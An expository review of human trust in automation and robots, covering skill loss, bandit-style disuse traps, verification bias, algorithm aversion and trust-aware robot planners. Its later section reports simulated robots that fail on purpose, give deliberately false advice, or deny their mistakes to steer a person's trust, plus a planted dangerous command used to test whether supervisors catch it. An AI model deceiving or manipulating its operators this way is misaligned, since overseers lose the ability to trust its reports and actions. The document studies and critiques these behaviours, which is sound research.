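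How much manual skill people need to keep depends on what happens when the machine stops. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. A delivery robot that can pull over and wait for a porter to carry the sample upstairs needs no skilled driver in reserve. But an aircraft can't stop in flight, so someone or something must keep it stable. Some failures, such as those in certain nuclear reactors, develop within seconds, too fast for human skill to help. Bainbridge argues that such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, and that it shouldn't be built without one if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

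Many jobs fall somewhere in between, and for these the loss of skill may be worth accepting. Suppose the robot completes 95% of its deliveries, and the operator used to complete 85% by hand but now completes 60%. If the robot is out of service for 2% of deliveries, the lost skill lowers the overall success rate by half a percentage point, while the robot raises it by almost ten. The hospital should accept that trade unless the robot tends to break down when deliveries matter most, such as during a power cut that stops the lifts and fills the emergency department.

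The calculation leaves out the skill needed to check the machine's work. A worker who can no longer steer the robot can still see that it has taken a sample to the wrong ward. But a doctor uses the same skill to find a polyp and to notice that the AI has missed one. When that skill fades, the doctor gets worse at finding polyps without the AI and notices fewer of its failures, so skill loss and high-trust lock-in can reinforce each other.

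People who need to keep a skill have to practise it. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or a simulator if that is impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling work with the AI off and recording performance separately with and without it. Nobody has established how much practice is enough. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, with the default decay strength, a person who did a tenth of the tasks by hand would end up with a skill of only about 0.05, but real skills may fade far more slowly.

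Some operators may take manual control without a schedule. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much their skill mattered to them.

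## Why a sensible operator may stop trying the robot

A worker can choose to steer the robot by joystick just because she correctly judges that the next delivery is more likely to succeed if she does. Unlike Bainbridge's night-shift operators, she doesn't have to prefer manual control, distrust machines or misread any evidence.

Statisticians and economists call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with different payout rates and can learn about a machine only by playing it. The gambler can exploit, by playing the machine that looks best so far, or explore, by playing another in case it is better. The hospital worker similarly chooses between making a delivery herself and sending the robot. She knows from long experience how often her own deliveries succeed, but she can learn how often the robot's succeed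 only by sending it.

### One delivery at a time

Suppose the worker succeeds on 70% of deliveries when she steers by hand. A new robot is either good, with a 90% success rate, or poor, with a 50% success rate, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that it is good. Her expected success rate for the robot is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66, so if she considers only the next delivery, she steers. She learns nothing about the robot by steering, so she makes the same choice tomorrow. A good robot could go unused for years this way, even though it has never failed.

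If she tried the robot once and it succeeded, the chance that it is good would rise, by Bayes' rule, to 0.36 / 0.66, or about 55%, and its expected success rate would rise to 71.8%, just above her own. If it failed, the chance that it is good would drop to about 12% and its expected success rate to 54.7%.

The trial loses her an expected 0.04 of a delivery, the difference between 0.70 and 0.66. It has a 66% chance of success, and after a success, each delivery she gives the robot gains an expected 0.018. Before the trial, the expected gain from each later delivery is therefore 0.66 × 0.018 = 0.012. Three later deliveries would recover 0.036, and four would recover 0.048. So trying the robot once, and keeping it after a success, is worthwhile if at least five deliveries remain, including the trial.

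She can do better by returning to the joystick at the first failure. A second success would raise the robot's expected success rate to 77%, while a failure after the first success would lower it to 58%. Under this plan, a trial is worthwhile even with only three deliveries left.

Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on whether you count one worker's remaining deliveries or the whole hospital's. Suppose ten temporary workers each have two deliveries left. That is too few for any of them to justify a trial, but the hospital has twenty deliveries ahead and would gain if one worker tried the robot and told the others. Even workers who stay longer may wait for a colleague to go first, because whoever runs the trial bears the whole burden, while everyone can use what it reveals.

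### The best plan can lose a good robot

Planning ahead makes a permanent mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. With ten deliveries to go, the worker's best plan is to start with the robot and abandon it if either of the first two deliveries fails. After two successes, she should forgive one failure. A good robot has a 19% chance of failing at least one of the first two deliveries. If it does, she steers for the rest of the ten and learns nothing more about the robot. As fewer deliveries remain, she has even less reason to try it again.

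She is right to follow this plan, because it gives her an average of 7.35 successful deliveries out of ten, compared with 7 if she always steers, and no other plan does better with what she knows at the start. With a hundred deliveries ahead, she should keep trying the robot after a failure on the first delivery but give up if the second fails too, which happens with a good robot one time in a hundred.

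Economists have known about this since 1974, when Rothschild showed that a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price often faces a two-armed bandit problem, as *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* recounts. Even a seller who experiments optimally may settle permanently on the wrong price, because after enough disappointing sales another experiment no longer seems worth its cost.

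Komiyama and Noda (2024) found a similar problem in hiring, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* in the journal *Management Science*. In their model, a rational and unprejudiced firm has less information about applicants from a smaller group and may underestimate them. If it does, it hires few of them and learns little more, so the low estimate can persist. Komiyama and Noda propose a temporary subsidy for hiring from that group, which would give the firm the data it lacks.

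Letting software choose would not necessarily help. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) shows that widely used bandit algorithms become risk-averse without being designed to. They tend to favour an option with a fixed reward over one whose reward varies, even if the fixed reward is no higher on average. A program choosing between a familiar driver and an unpredictable robot might therefore come to favour the driver too.

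All these calculations assume that the robot stays the same. Suppose the first delivery fails, so the worker thinks there is a 12% chance that the robot is good. The supplier then releases an update that has a one-in-three chance of turning a poor robot into a good one. The chance that the robot is good rises to 41%, slightly higher than before the first trial, so she should try it again if she has at least three deliveries left. But she has to hear about the update, because she can't detect it while steering.

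### The hot stove effect

Most people go back to what worked and avoid what didn't, rather than planning ten deliveries ahead. This habit alone produces the hot stove effect that Denrell and March described. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a stove lid again, even a cold one.

The effect occurs because people are more likely to correct overestimates than underestimates. Someone who overestimates an option keeps choosing it, and further results bring the estimate down, whereas someone who underestimates it stops choosing it and gets no further results. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review of this research, gives the example of restaurants. A diner who has a lucky first meal at a mediocre restaurant will go back and discover that it is mediocre, but one who first visits a good restaurant on a bad night may never return and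 so never learn that the night was an exception.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale to Denrell's learners, who take ten more observations after a good start but only one more after a bad start. Suppose the true average is zero, and one learner's first two observations average +1 while another's average −1. In expectation, the first learner's estimate then falls to about 0.17 (2/12), but the second learner's rises only to about −0.67 (−2/3). Both estimates started equally far from the truth, but the second ends up four times as far from it as the first. The bias grows when payoffs vary more, because the early averages then tend to be further from the truth.

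Denrell proves that using Bayes' rule, which gives less weight to small samples, only partly prevents this. He considers learners who draw options from a known range and take larger samples of those that look good at first. If the payoffs and the range both follow a normal distribution, the learners' estimates are correct on average, but more than half of the learners end up with an estimate below the average for the range. Many modest underestimates balance fewer, larger overestimates. Most workers in a hospital could therefore rate a typical robot too low even if they all reasoned perfectly.

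The hot stove effect makes high-trust lock-in unlikely as long as people notice failures, since they keep testing anything they overrate. But if a worker notices only one failure in five, a robot that fails half the time seems to her to succeed 90% of the time, which is exactly what she expects from a good one. The more she uses it, the surer she becomes that it is good. Unless she allows for the failures she misses, both too much trust and too little can last.

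### A doctor who checks only some advice

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models someone who never explores but still gets some evidence. The example is a doctor deciding, with a machine's advice, whether a patient needs a biopsy. Because the stakes are high, the doctor always makes the choice that looks best for the current patient and never takes a biopsy just to test the machine.

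The doctor judges each patient positive or negative, and the machine gives its own recommendation. She knows her own accuracy, but not whether the machine is better or worse. She combines the two opinions and takes a biopsy if the chance of disease reaches a set level. The result shows whether the machine was right, and she updates her belief about it with Bayes' rule. If she takes no biopsy, she doesn't find out and leaves her belief unchanged. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

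Suppose, as an invented example, that a doctor classifies 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy patients correctly. Her machine could be a better one, which gets 90% of each group right, or a worse one, which gets 70% right. One patient in ten is sick, and she takes a biopsy when the chance of disease is at least 10%. When she and the machine disagree, she should follow the machine if she thinks it is more likely to be the better one, and otherwise follow her own judgement.

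Suppose the machine is in fact better, and she follows its advice. Out of 1,000 patients, it flags 90 of the 100 who are sick and 90 of the 900 who are healthy, so half the biopsies find nothing. A worse machine is three times as likely to flag a healthy patient, so each false alarm cuts the odds that the machine is better to a third of what they were. Each correct alarm multiplies them by only 9/7. Her belief that the machine is better falls, and well before the thousandth patient she stops following it. The machine also correctly clears 810 healthy patients, but she doesn't biopsy them, so these correct results don't raise her belief.

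Once she follows her own judgement, she takes biopsies from patients she suspects, including some the machine has cleared. Many of those the machine cleared turn out to be healthy. These results show that the machine was right about them, so her belief in it rises until she follows its advice again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she will alternate between her own judgement and the machine's advice forever if the disease is rare enough.

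The opposite mistake can happen when the disease is common. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients are sick, the doctor takes a biopsy when the chance of disease is at least 70%, and the machine is worse than she is. If she follows the machine, it flags 490 of the sick patients and 90 of the 300 healthy ones. The correct alarms outweigh the false ones, so she becomes more confident in the machine, and she never learns about the 210 sick patients it missed. If she had started by following her own judgement, she would have found some of those misses and come to distrust it. Whether she ends up trusting the machine depends on her starting belief and early luck.

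De Véricourt and Gurkan prove results for both types of machine. The next table lists them alongside the thresholds calculated from the invented figures.

| Machine | Share of patients who are sick | What the doctor comes to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the doctor | Up to about 33% | She wavers forever |
| Better than the doctor | Above 33% | She learns that it is better |
| Worse than the doctor | Up to about 65% | She learns that it is worse |
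| Worse than the doctor | Above 65% | She may learn the truth or become certain that it is better |

The last row is a form of high-trust lock-in, with missed patients in place of misdelivered samples. But no row contains a disuse trap, because a doctor in this model never rejects a better machine for good. If she ignores the machine, it still gives a recommendation for every patient, and she can check that recommendation whenever she orders a biopsy. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who always follows her own judgement eventually learns which type of machine she has. The hospital worker can't learn this way, because while she steers, the robot makes no deliveries for her to check.

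A doctor will reject a better machine permanently only if she has an extra bias. De Véricourt and Gurkan let her give the machine's errors more weight than Bayes' rule does. With the invented figures, she rejects a better machine for good if she gives each error slightly more than twice its proper weight. This bias does more lasting damage than merely favouring her own opinion when she decides about a patient, which, within certain limits, leaves the possible outcomes the same as for an unbiased doctor.

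Even without that bias, the doctor reasons imperfectly, because she ignores every patient who has no biopsy. Those cases contain some information, since a better machine agrees with her more often than a worse one does. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she would learn the truth if she took full account of it. She would also learn the truth if she found out what happened to every patient, for instance through later check-ups.

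Some tasks provide that information automatically. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) study decisions whose outcome shows what either choice would have earned. For example, a trader who turns down a stock that an AI recommended can still watch its price. People in this position don't need to explore, although they may still need many decisions to learn when to follow the advice. Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks don't provide this feedback. The doctor's biopsies and the worker's deliveries are among those tasks.

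The special issue's introduction draws practical guidance from de Véricourt and Gurkan's model. If a doctor is still unsure about a machine after a long time, it is probably better than she is, and if she consistently overrides it, it is probably worse. This follows from the table, where only a better machine leaves her unsure and only a worse one can end up permanently distrusted. But consistent overriding can mislead a manager, because doctors who give too much weight to a machine's errors would also override a better machine forever.

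### Do people simply dislike algorithms?

People can override a better machine without any aversion to it, as De Véricourt and Gurkan's doctor shows. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from their business school, ESMT Berlin, also stresses this. The worker with the 66% estimate shows that people can even avoid using the machine altogether without aversion. A manager who sees staff override a good machine may still conclude that they are prejudiced against it. Algorithm aversion is the term researchers use when people prefer human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) attributes it to several mechanisms, including a desire for agency.

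In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence more quickly in an algorithm they had seen err than in themselves after their own errors. This is one influential explanation of algorithm aversion. If operators reacted the same way to a robot, a few early failures would be more likely to start a disuse trap, and their own failures at the joystick would do less to end it.

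Lin, in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, tested this explanation with data on 221,000 insulin-dosing decisions by patients who could use an algorithm or their own judgement. Contrary to the explanation, patients reduced their use of the algorithm after one of its mistakes by less than they increased it after one of their own. A laboratory experiment then found that people favoured themselves in one-off decisions, as in the 2015 experiments, but favoured the algorithm when they made the same kind of decision repeatedly.

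An operator's work is more like the repeated decisions, so the insulin study is the better guide to what happens after the first few deliveries. It suggests a way out of the disuse trap that the minimal model lacks. If the worker has a bad week at the joystick and her estimate of her own success rate drops below 66%, she should send the robot even if she considers only the next delivery. In an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024), described in the special issue's introduction, managers had also been overconfident in themselves, and those who received feedback on their own hiring performance delegated to an algorithm 50% of the time, up from 34%.

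However, Lee and Moray's operators kept manual control of their simulated plant even when they were failing badly. This may be because handing over a plant in a crisis is a bigger step than taking advice on a routine dose. Insulin patients also make the same decision repeatedly, so if they use both methods, they keep getting evidence about both. Patients who have given up on the algorithm can't react to mistakes they no longer see, so the comparison mostly describes patients who still use it. We can't tell from it how many gave up the algorithm early and never went back.

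People may also override a machine for reasons unrelated to what they have learned about it. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models workers who know whether they are more or less skilled than an algorithm, when other people don't. Ideally, only the more skilled workers would override it. But if overriding is a sign of skill, a less skilled worker may do it too, to protect their reputation. That worker already knows the algorithm is better, so more trials would not change their behaviour.

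### When not to explore

Trying the robot has risks, and sometimes an operator is right never to try it. In the delivery example, a failed trial loses one delivery, just as a failure at the joystick does. But suppose a poor robot also has a 1% chance of injuring a patient on each run, while a good robot never does. The worker thinks there is a 60% chance the robot is poor, so her first trial carries a 0.6% risk of an injury.

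Suppose the hospital has 1,000 deliveries ahead. Even if it could find out immediately and without any loss which kind of robot it had, the robot would add an average of only 0.4 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 80 successful deliveries. The trial therefore can't be worthwhile if the hospital considers an injury worse than about 13,300 failed deliveries (80 ÷ 0.006). Most hospitals presumably do, and they would be right to refuse the trial even if the robot was good.

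Trials are also a poor way to learn about rare disasters. A robot with a 1% chance of injuring someone on each run would get through 100 runs without an injury 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that the injury rate was below one in a thousand, the hospital would need about 3,000 runs without an injury. A worker who tries the robot a few times and finds that it works therefore learns almost nothing about its safety, even though those runs are some evidence of its success rate.

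Who takes the risk also matters. In the bandit problem, the gambler who risks money on an experiment also collects the winnings. A doctor who followed an untested machine to see how good it was would put today's patient at risk mainly for the benefit of later ones. De Véricourt and Gurkan's doctor does what is best for each patient, as most patients would want, so she remains uncertain about the machine. If a robot loses a load of clean linen, nobody gets hurt, so the same worker can reasonably let it carry linen but not blood.

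General remedies for the hot stove effect also have a drawback. Denrell and March found that people try more new and risky options if they adapt less precisely or remember past results less reliably. But forgetful operators, like those in Gao and Lee's model, go back to a broken machine as readily as to a repaired one. Hospital staff need to remember past failures when a single failure could kill someone.

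## Actions a robot can take to test or win trust

A distrustful operator may never try the robot again, but the robot can act first. It can offer to make a delivery alone, choose which delivery to offer, or ask for help with a hard one. People often call all such actions probing, though their aims differ. A trust probe is an action the robot takes partly to find out how much the operator trusts it. A competence demonstration is one it takes partly to give the operator evidence of its ability. A vigilance check is a deliberate test of whether an operator who relies on the robot would notice a failure.

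### One action, several effects

Suppose the hospital robot offers to take a cart of clean linen to a ward by itself. The worker's answer is some evidence of her trust, and a successful run would be evidence of the robot's ability. But the offer is a weak trust probe, because lost linen harms nobody and she might accept even if she has little trust in the robot. An offer to carry a blood sample would reveal more about her trust, since she would probably refuse it if her trust was low. But carrying the sample would also be a much riskier way to demonstrate the robot's ability.

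A vigilance check can work against a demonstration. Say the hospital has the robot take an empty box to the wrong ward to see whether the worker notices. If she does, the hospital learns that she is watching, but her trust in the robot will drop unless someone tells her the failure was staged. A long run of perfect deliveries wins her trust, but it also gives her less reason to watch and doesn't show whether she would catch a mistake.

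### Why following trust is not enough

The simplest rule that Li and Zhang considered makes a robot's autonomy proportional to its estimate of the operator's trust. Under this rule, both the operator's trust and the robot's estimate of it can get stuck. The estimate can get stuck because the robot learns about trust from the operator's choices, and in manual mode she makes few choices that depend on trust.

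*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) shows how low trust can keep a robot from acting alone. Participants supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. For each object, the robot either reached for it alone, unless the participant interrupted, or asked the participant to steer the arm with a joystick. The researchers fitted a model with high and low trust to the choices of 33 students. When obstacles made an object hard to reach, students let the robot try 94% of the time if their trust was high and 43% if it was low. When the robot asked for help, they took over every time, whatever their trust.

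Suppose the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that the operator's trust is high. If it reaches for a hard object and she lets it, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 48%. If she interrupts, the estimate drops to 4%. If it asks for help, the estimate stays at 30%, because she would take over whether her trust was high or low. A robot that always asks for help therefore can't discover that a colleague's praise has raised her trust, and it could stay in manual mode even though she would let it act.

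Li and Zhang's robots are less exposed to this because they also use the operator's messages, which keep coming when autonomy is low. But Li and Zhang suggest that in safety-critical work the robot might act on a pessimistic estimate of trust instead of the average. If it estimates trust at 0.6 but calculates a fair chance that trust is only 0.3, it would act on something closer to 0.3. A period in manual mode with little new evidence could then make the robot less certain of the operator's trust and lower its autonomy further, without any sign that her trust had fallen.

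### Planning around hidden trust

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, designed a robot that plans around trust it can't see. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard framework for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. In their trust-POMDP, the hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot holds a belief, which is a probability for each of the seven levels, and updates it after every action. It then compares its options by the following sum:

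value of an action = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the belief that follows

Here γ, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. The second term covers both what an action reveals about trust and how it changes trust. An action with a poor immediate reward can therefore be the best choice if it makes later actions more rewarding.

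The robot needs two models for this calculation, one of how trust responds to events and one of how trust affects what people do. Chen and colleagues estimated both using data from 222 people who watched online videos of a robot arm clearing a table. The arm reached for one object at a time, and the participant either let it continue or took over. The human-robot team's points depended on the object and the outcome.

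| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three sealed water bottles | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. When the person took over, trust stayed the same or fell slightly. People took over most often for the glass and least often for the bottles, which they let the robot handle even when their trust was low.

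Chen and colleagues then compared the trust-POMDP robot with one that ignored trust. The second robot went for the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass, then the can and finally the bottles. The trust-POMDP robot began with the bottles and took the glass last. Both robots always succeeded when people let them try. Among 201 online participants, those with the trust-POMDP robot intervened 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. Another 20 people worked with a real robot arm in a laboratory, ten with each strategy. Nobody intervened for the can with the trust-POMDP robot, and people intervened 71% less often for the glass. Teams with the trust-POMDP robot scored significantly more points in both experiments.

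The order of the objects evidently made a difference, but the experiments don't show that the robot needed to estimate trust. A robot with a fixed rule to go from safe objects to fragile ones might have done just as well, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one. Their model of people's choices fitted the data only slightly better with trust than without it, and the version with trust had more adjustable parameters. Average trust over the task hardly differed between the two robots. The trust-POMDP robot seems to have gained mainly by reaching for the glass after trust had risen.

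### When to ask for help

The grocery robot can also ask for help, handing the job over before the operator takes it. A successful attempt earned the team 3 points, a failed one lost 4, a request for help earned 1 and an interrupted attempt earned nothing. The robot succeeded with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones. Mangalindan and colleagues used their fitted model to compute the best policy. Under that policy, the robot never asks for help with easy objects, and it asks for help with hard ones unless it estimates the probability that trust is high to be above about 0.73.

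Comparing immediate rewards, with no planning, gives nearly the same threshold. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. After allowing for interruptions, an attempt is worth 1.18 points when trust is high and 0.54 when it is low. Asking is worth 1 point, so the two options break even when the probability of high trust is 0.73. Planning ahead therefore seems to have added almost nothing in this task. The robot attempted hard objects when the immediate reward justified it, rather than to test trust.

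Eighteen new participants worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help, for 40 objects each. Their median score was 84 with the first robot and 69 with the second, a significant difference, and they also rated their trust higher after working with the first. The gap in scores is larger than the fitted model would suggest. The model predicts an average of about 76 points for the robot that never asked, and only about 79 even for a robot whose operator always trusted it. Either the model leaves out some benefit of asking, or chance widened the gap.

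Whether this robot could get stuck depends on how often asking for help raises trust, which is uncertain. In the model, a request for help with a hard object turns low trust into high trust 13% of the time, perhaps because people see the robot as careful. If the robot was certain that trust was low, ten such requests would bring its estimate of trust above the 0.73 threshold, and it would try a hard object again. But the standard error of that 13% is 17 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. A robot that assumed zero and kept the same threshold would create a disuse trap through its own caution. Once its estimate fell below the threshold, it would never try another hard object, because successes with easy objects don't raise low trust in the model either.

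Asking for help also reduces how much trust a job requires. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, treat this as an alternative to winning trust. They outline a framework in which a team can build trust, lower it when the robot's abilities no longer suit the task, or give people more control so that the trust they already have is enough. At the hospital, a porter could meet the robot at the lift, so the worker would not have to trust it with the part of the trip she doubts most.

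### Tests of other planners

In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) tested a robot that first behaves as people expect and becomes more efficient once they trust it. They recruited 79 people, nearly all students, to supervise a robot on errands such as fetching coffee. The participants' map differed from the robot's, so the robot's shortest route often looked wrong to them. In each of ten rounds, a participant either watched the robot and could stop it, or labelled images for extra points and risked a penalty if the robot failed. The trust-aware robot took the route people expected at the two lower levels of trust and its own best route at the two higher ones.

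In the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with this robot, 0.55 with one that chose its route at random and 0.39 with one that always took its own best route. A robot that always took the expected route won trust faster, but its routes and the time people spent watching it cost significantly more. Zahedi and colleagues excluded participants who had watched in three rounds or fewer, because they had seen too little of the robot's behaviour. These participants were also the most likely to miss a failure, so the results provide little evidence about high-trust lock-in.

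The 2025 delivery experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues produced the kind of model such a planner needs, and they present it as groundwork for one, but they didn't run a planner. Heron (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, reports a pilot study in which people worked face to face with a robot that managed the whole conversation without a hidden human operator. One version of the robot offered help unprompted, based on what it inferred about the interaction, and the other only answered when asked. Heron concludes that trust comes from how the interaction unfolds, within limits set by how well the person and robot can communicate. Planners like Chen and colleagues' assume that the robot can read a person's choices correctly, and Heron's conclusion is a reason to doubt that assumption outside simple tasks.

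### A demonstration worked out in numbers

A robot has to choose a job on which to demonstrate its ability. Safe jobs carry little risk, but success at them may not persuade anyone. In Chen and colleagues' table task, trust rose when the robot moved water bottles. In the grocery task, by contrast, success with an easy object never turned low trust into high trust, but success with a hard one did 64% of the time. Both estimates are rough, because participants seldom had low trust, but the difference makes sense, since a worker who already expects the robot to manage linen learns little from watching it do so.

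This example assumes that a linen run does persuade her and that her trust follows the minimal model. Her trust is 0.56, just under the switching threshold of 0.6. The payoffs come from the delivery experiment, where a successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100 and steering earned 30. The robot succeeds 90% of the time, so it averages 35 points, 5 more than the worker earns by steering. During a demonstration, a porter walks behind the robot, which subtracts another 20 points.

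A successful demonstration then earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, the same as steering. A failed one scores −120, or 150 points less. With a 10% chance of failure, a demonstration earns an average of 15 points less than steering. It also has a 90% chance of raising the worker's trust to 0.648, after which she starts sending the robot out alone. Each of those later deliveries gains 5 points on average, so the demonstration is worthwhile if a success leads to at least four of them (15 ÷ (0.9 × 5) ≈ 3.3).

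If the demonstration fails, her trust drops to 0.448. One success would then raise it only to 0.558, so the robot needs two in a row. After a second failure, it needs three. The table shows the loss from each attempt, assuming the robot stops trying at the next failure.

| Demonstrations failed so far | Successes in a row needed | Chance of getting them | Average cost | Later deliveries needed to pay for it |
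|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 90% | 15 points | 3.3 |
| One | 2 | 81% | 28.5 points | 7.0 |
| Two | 3 | 73% | 40.7 points | 11.2 |

A failed demonstration therefore deepens the trap, because it uses up 150 points and roughly doubles what the robot must do to regain the worker's trust. The table also gives a stopping rule. If the robot is on loan and the worker would give it about ten deliveries to make alone once it regained her trust, it should attempt a demonstration, try again if that fails, and stop after a second failure.

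In a permanent job, regaining the worker's trust could bring more than a hundred autonomous deliveries. That benefit would nearly always outweigh the downside of another attempt, so the hospital would have reason to stop trying only if it doubted the robot. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing three attempts in a row, so after three failures the hospital should suspect that the robot is less reliable than that and that the worker is right to keep steering.

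The choice of load can matter more than the number of attempts. If the robot carried blood samples in its demonstration, and losing one counted as −1,000 points, the average loss would rise from 15 points to 105. A success would have to lead to 24 later linen deliveries to make up for that.

### Checking an operator who trusts too much

Zahedi and colleagues' planner saves effort partly because people stop watching the robot. In their model, the supervisor is less likely to watch as trust rises, and trust rises further when the robot reaches its goal unwatched. This is harmless as long as the robot's model of the task is correct. They acknowledge that it may be wrong, and suggest that the planner should then include a small chance of failing unwatched, with a large penalty for doing so. The robot would have less reason to seek complete trust, but it would still lack information about whether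 its supervisor would notice a failure.

A vigilance check answers that question directly. The experiment in which most paid testers of Claude Code approved a planted dangerous command was a large-scale vigilance check. At the hospital, five staged failures could be enough to judge one worker. Someone who notices 80% of failures would catch at least three of the five 94% of the time, while someone who notices 20% would do so only 6% of the time. The staged failures have to look like ordinary ones, and the hospital should reveal them soon afterwards so that a worker who catches them doesn't conclude that the robot is worse than it is.

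Some experiments tried to restore vigilance. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, used the same kind of flight task in which busy volunteers had missed most of the faults that the software overlooked. Participants flew three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second, some of them monitored the engine gauges by hand for ten minutes before the software took over again. Everyone had detected few of the software's failures up to then, but those who had monitored the gauges by hand detected significantly more afterwards.

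A short return to manual control can therefore help even if nobody suspects a problem, and it gives the operator some practice. The hospital doesn't learn from it how much the operator was missing before. A robot in the disuse trap needs the opposite, a short period of autonomy.

Another option is to let trainees see failures. In the life-support simulation, people who had seen the aid fail in training tended to skip fewer checks. This would help less with people who check everything and still follow the wrong advice.

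### Planners that mislead

A robot that can plan around trust may also learn to exploit it. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that would drop the wine glass nine times in ten, so the team did better if the person took over. They also allowed the robot to fail on purpose. In the best plan, the robot reached for the can first to test the partner's trust. If the simulated partner let the robot take it, the robot inferred that trust was high and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the partner would step in when it reached for the glass. If the partner took over the can, the robot did not fail on purpose.

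This plan gives people false evidence about how well the robot handles the bottles, which brings their trust closer to how well it handles the glass. Chen and colleagues used staged failures because their arm couldn't speak. A robot that could say "please take the glass" could get the same result honestly, so designers can avoid some manipulation by choosing which actions to give the planner.

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) reports a worse case in simulation. A robot scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear before entering each one. The paper compares two assumptions about how a person with low trust responds. Under the disuse model, the person ignores the advice and uses their own judgement. Under the reverse-psychology model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

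A robot that assumed reverse psychology, meaning that a distrustful person does the opposite of what it advises, gave false advice whenever trust was low so that the person would do the right thing. When trust was middling, it sometimes gave false advice to lower trust, because a failure changed trust more than a success did and a thoroughly distrustful person was as predictable as a trusting one. Under the disuse model, in which a distrustful person ignores the advice, the robot didn't manipulate the person because it had nothing to gain from false advice.

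*ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) reports a similar result in a card game about bluffing. A robot trained only to maximise its team's performance learned to give its partner the opposite of good advice. But the simulated partner also tended to do the opposite of what the robot advised when trust was low, so both studies assume the behaviour that makes lying useful. Neither shows that real operators behave this way. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes use reverse psychology on each other, but that is different from a nurse sending a sample to Ward 4 because the robot suggested Ward 6.

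Wrongly assuming reverse psychology can also lower the team's score. With accurate sensors and a distrustful person who simply ignored the robot, as the disuse model predicts, the team averaged −711 points when the robot assumed disuse and behaved honestly, and −809 when it assumed reverse psychology and tried to trick the person. All scores were negative because they counted lost time and injuries.

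A planner could learn a more ordinary kind of manipulation from the delivery experiment. After a failure, denying the mistake preserved high trust better than any explanation or apology, so a robot programmed only to keep trust would always deny its mistakes. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot was at fault, but a designer would have to build that in as a limit on what the robot may say.

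### What a reward for trust costs

Guo and colleagues tried to stop the manipulation by rewarding the robot for gaining trust. They added a bonus to the task reward whenever the robot's advice turned out to be right. The bonus started at about 30 points and shrank to almost nothing by the last site, which encouraged the robot to build trust early and focus on the task later. With the bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most situations but returned to manipulation near the end.

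A robot rewarded for gaining trust may put trust ahead of the job. How much this affected the team depended on the person's starting trust. When trust started high, the bonus barely reduced the team's performance. The next table gives the averages for a robot with accurate sensors when trust started low, at 0.33.

| How the person behaves | What the robot assumes | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
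|---|---|---|---|
| Disuse | Disuse | −711 | −713 |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | −809 | −763 |
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 | −833 |

The bonus substantially hurt the team's performance only in the last row, where the robot had to give up a trick that worked in order to be honest. In the second row, the bonus partly protected the team from the robot's mistaken view of the person. But in Chen and colleagues' simulation with the unreliable glass, a robot that maximised trust with no regard for the task averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for one that maximised the team's points.

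It is possible to cap the loss in advance. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, give each state of the interaction a score, Φ, that depends on trust. At each step, the robot receives an extra reward of

γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state).

Over N steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state), because the terms in the middle cancel. The robot can't collect more by losing trust and winning it back. The first state is the same whatever the robot does, so the extra reward can distort its choices only through the final state. If the possible values of Φ(final state) differ by no more than ε/γᴺ, the robot gives up at most ε points of expected task reward.

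The designer picks ε, the most performance the hospital is willing to lose. In the simulation, a larger ε made the robot honest in more situations, and the loss stayed within the limit. The guarantee holds only if the model of the person is right, because the robot uses that model to find its best plan. It also limits only the average loss, so the hospital could still have one bad delivery that mattered a great deal.

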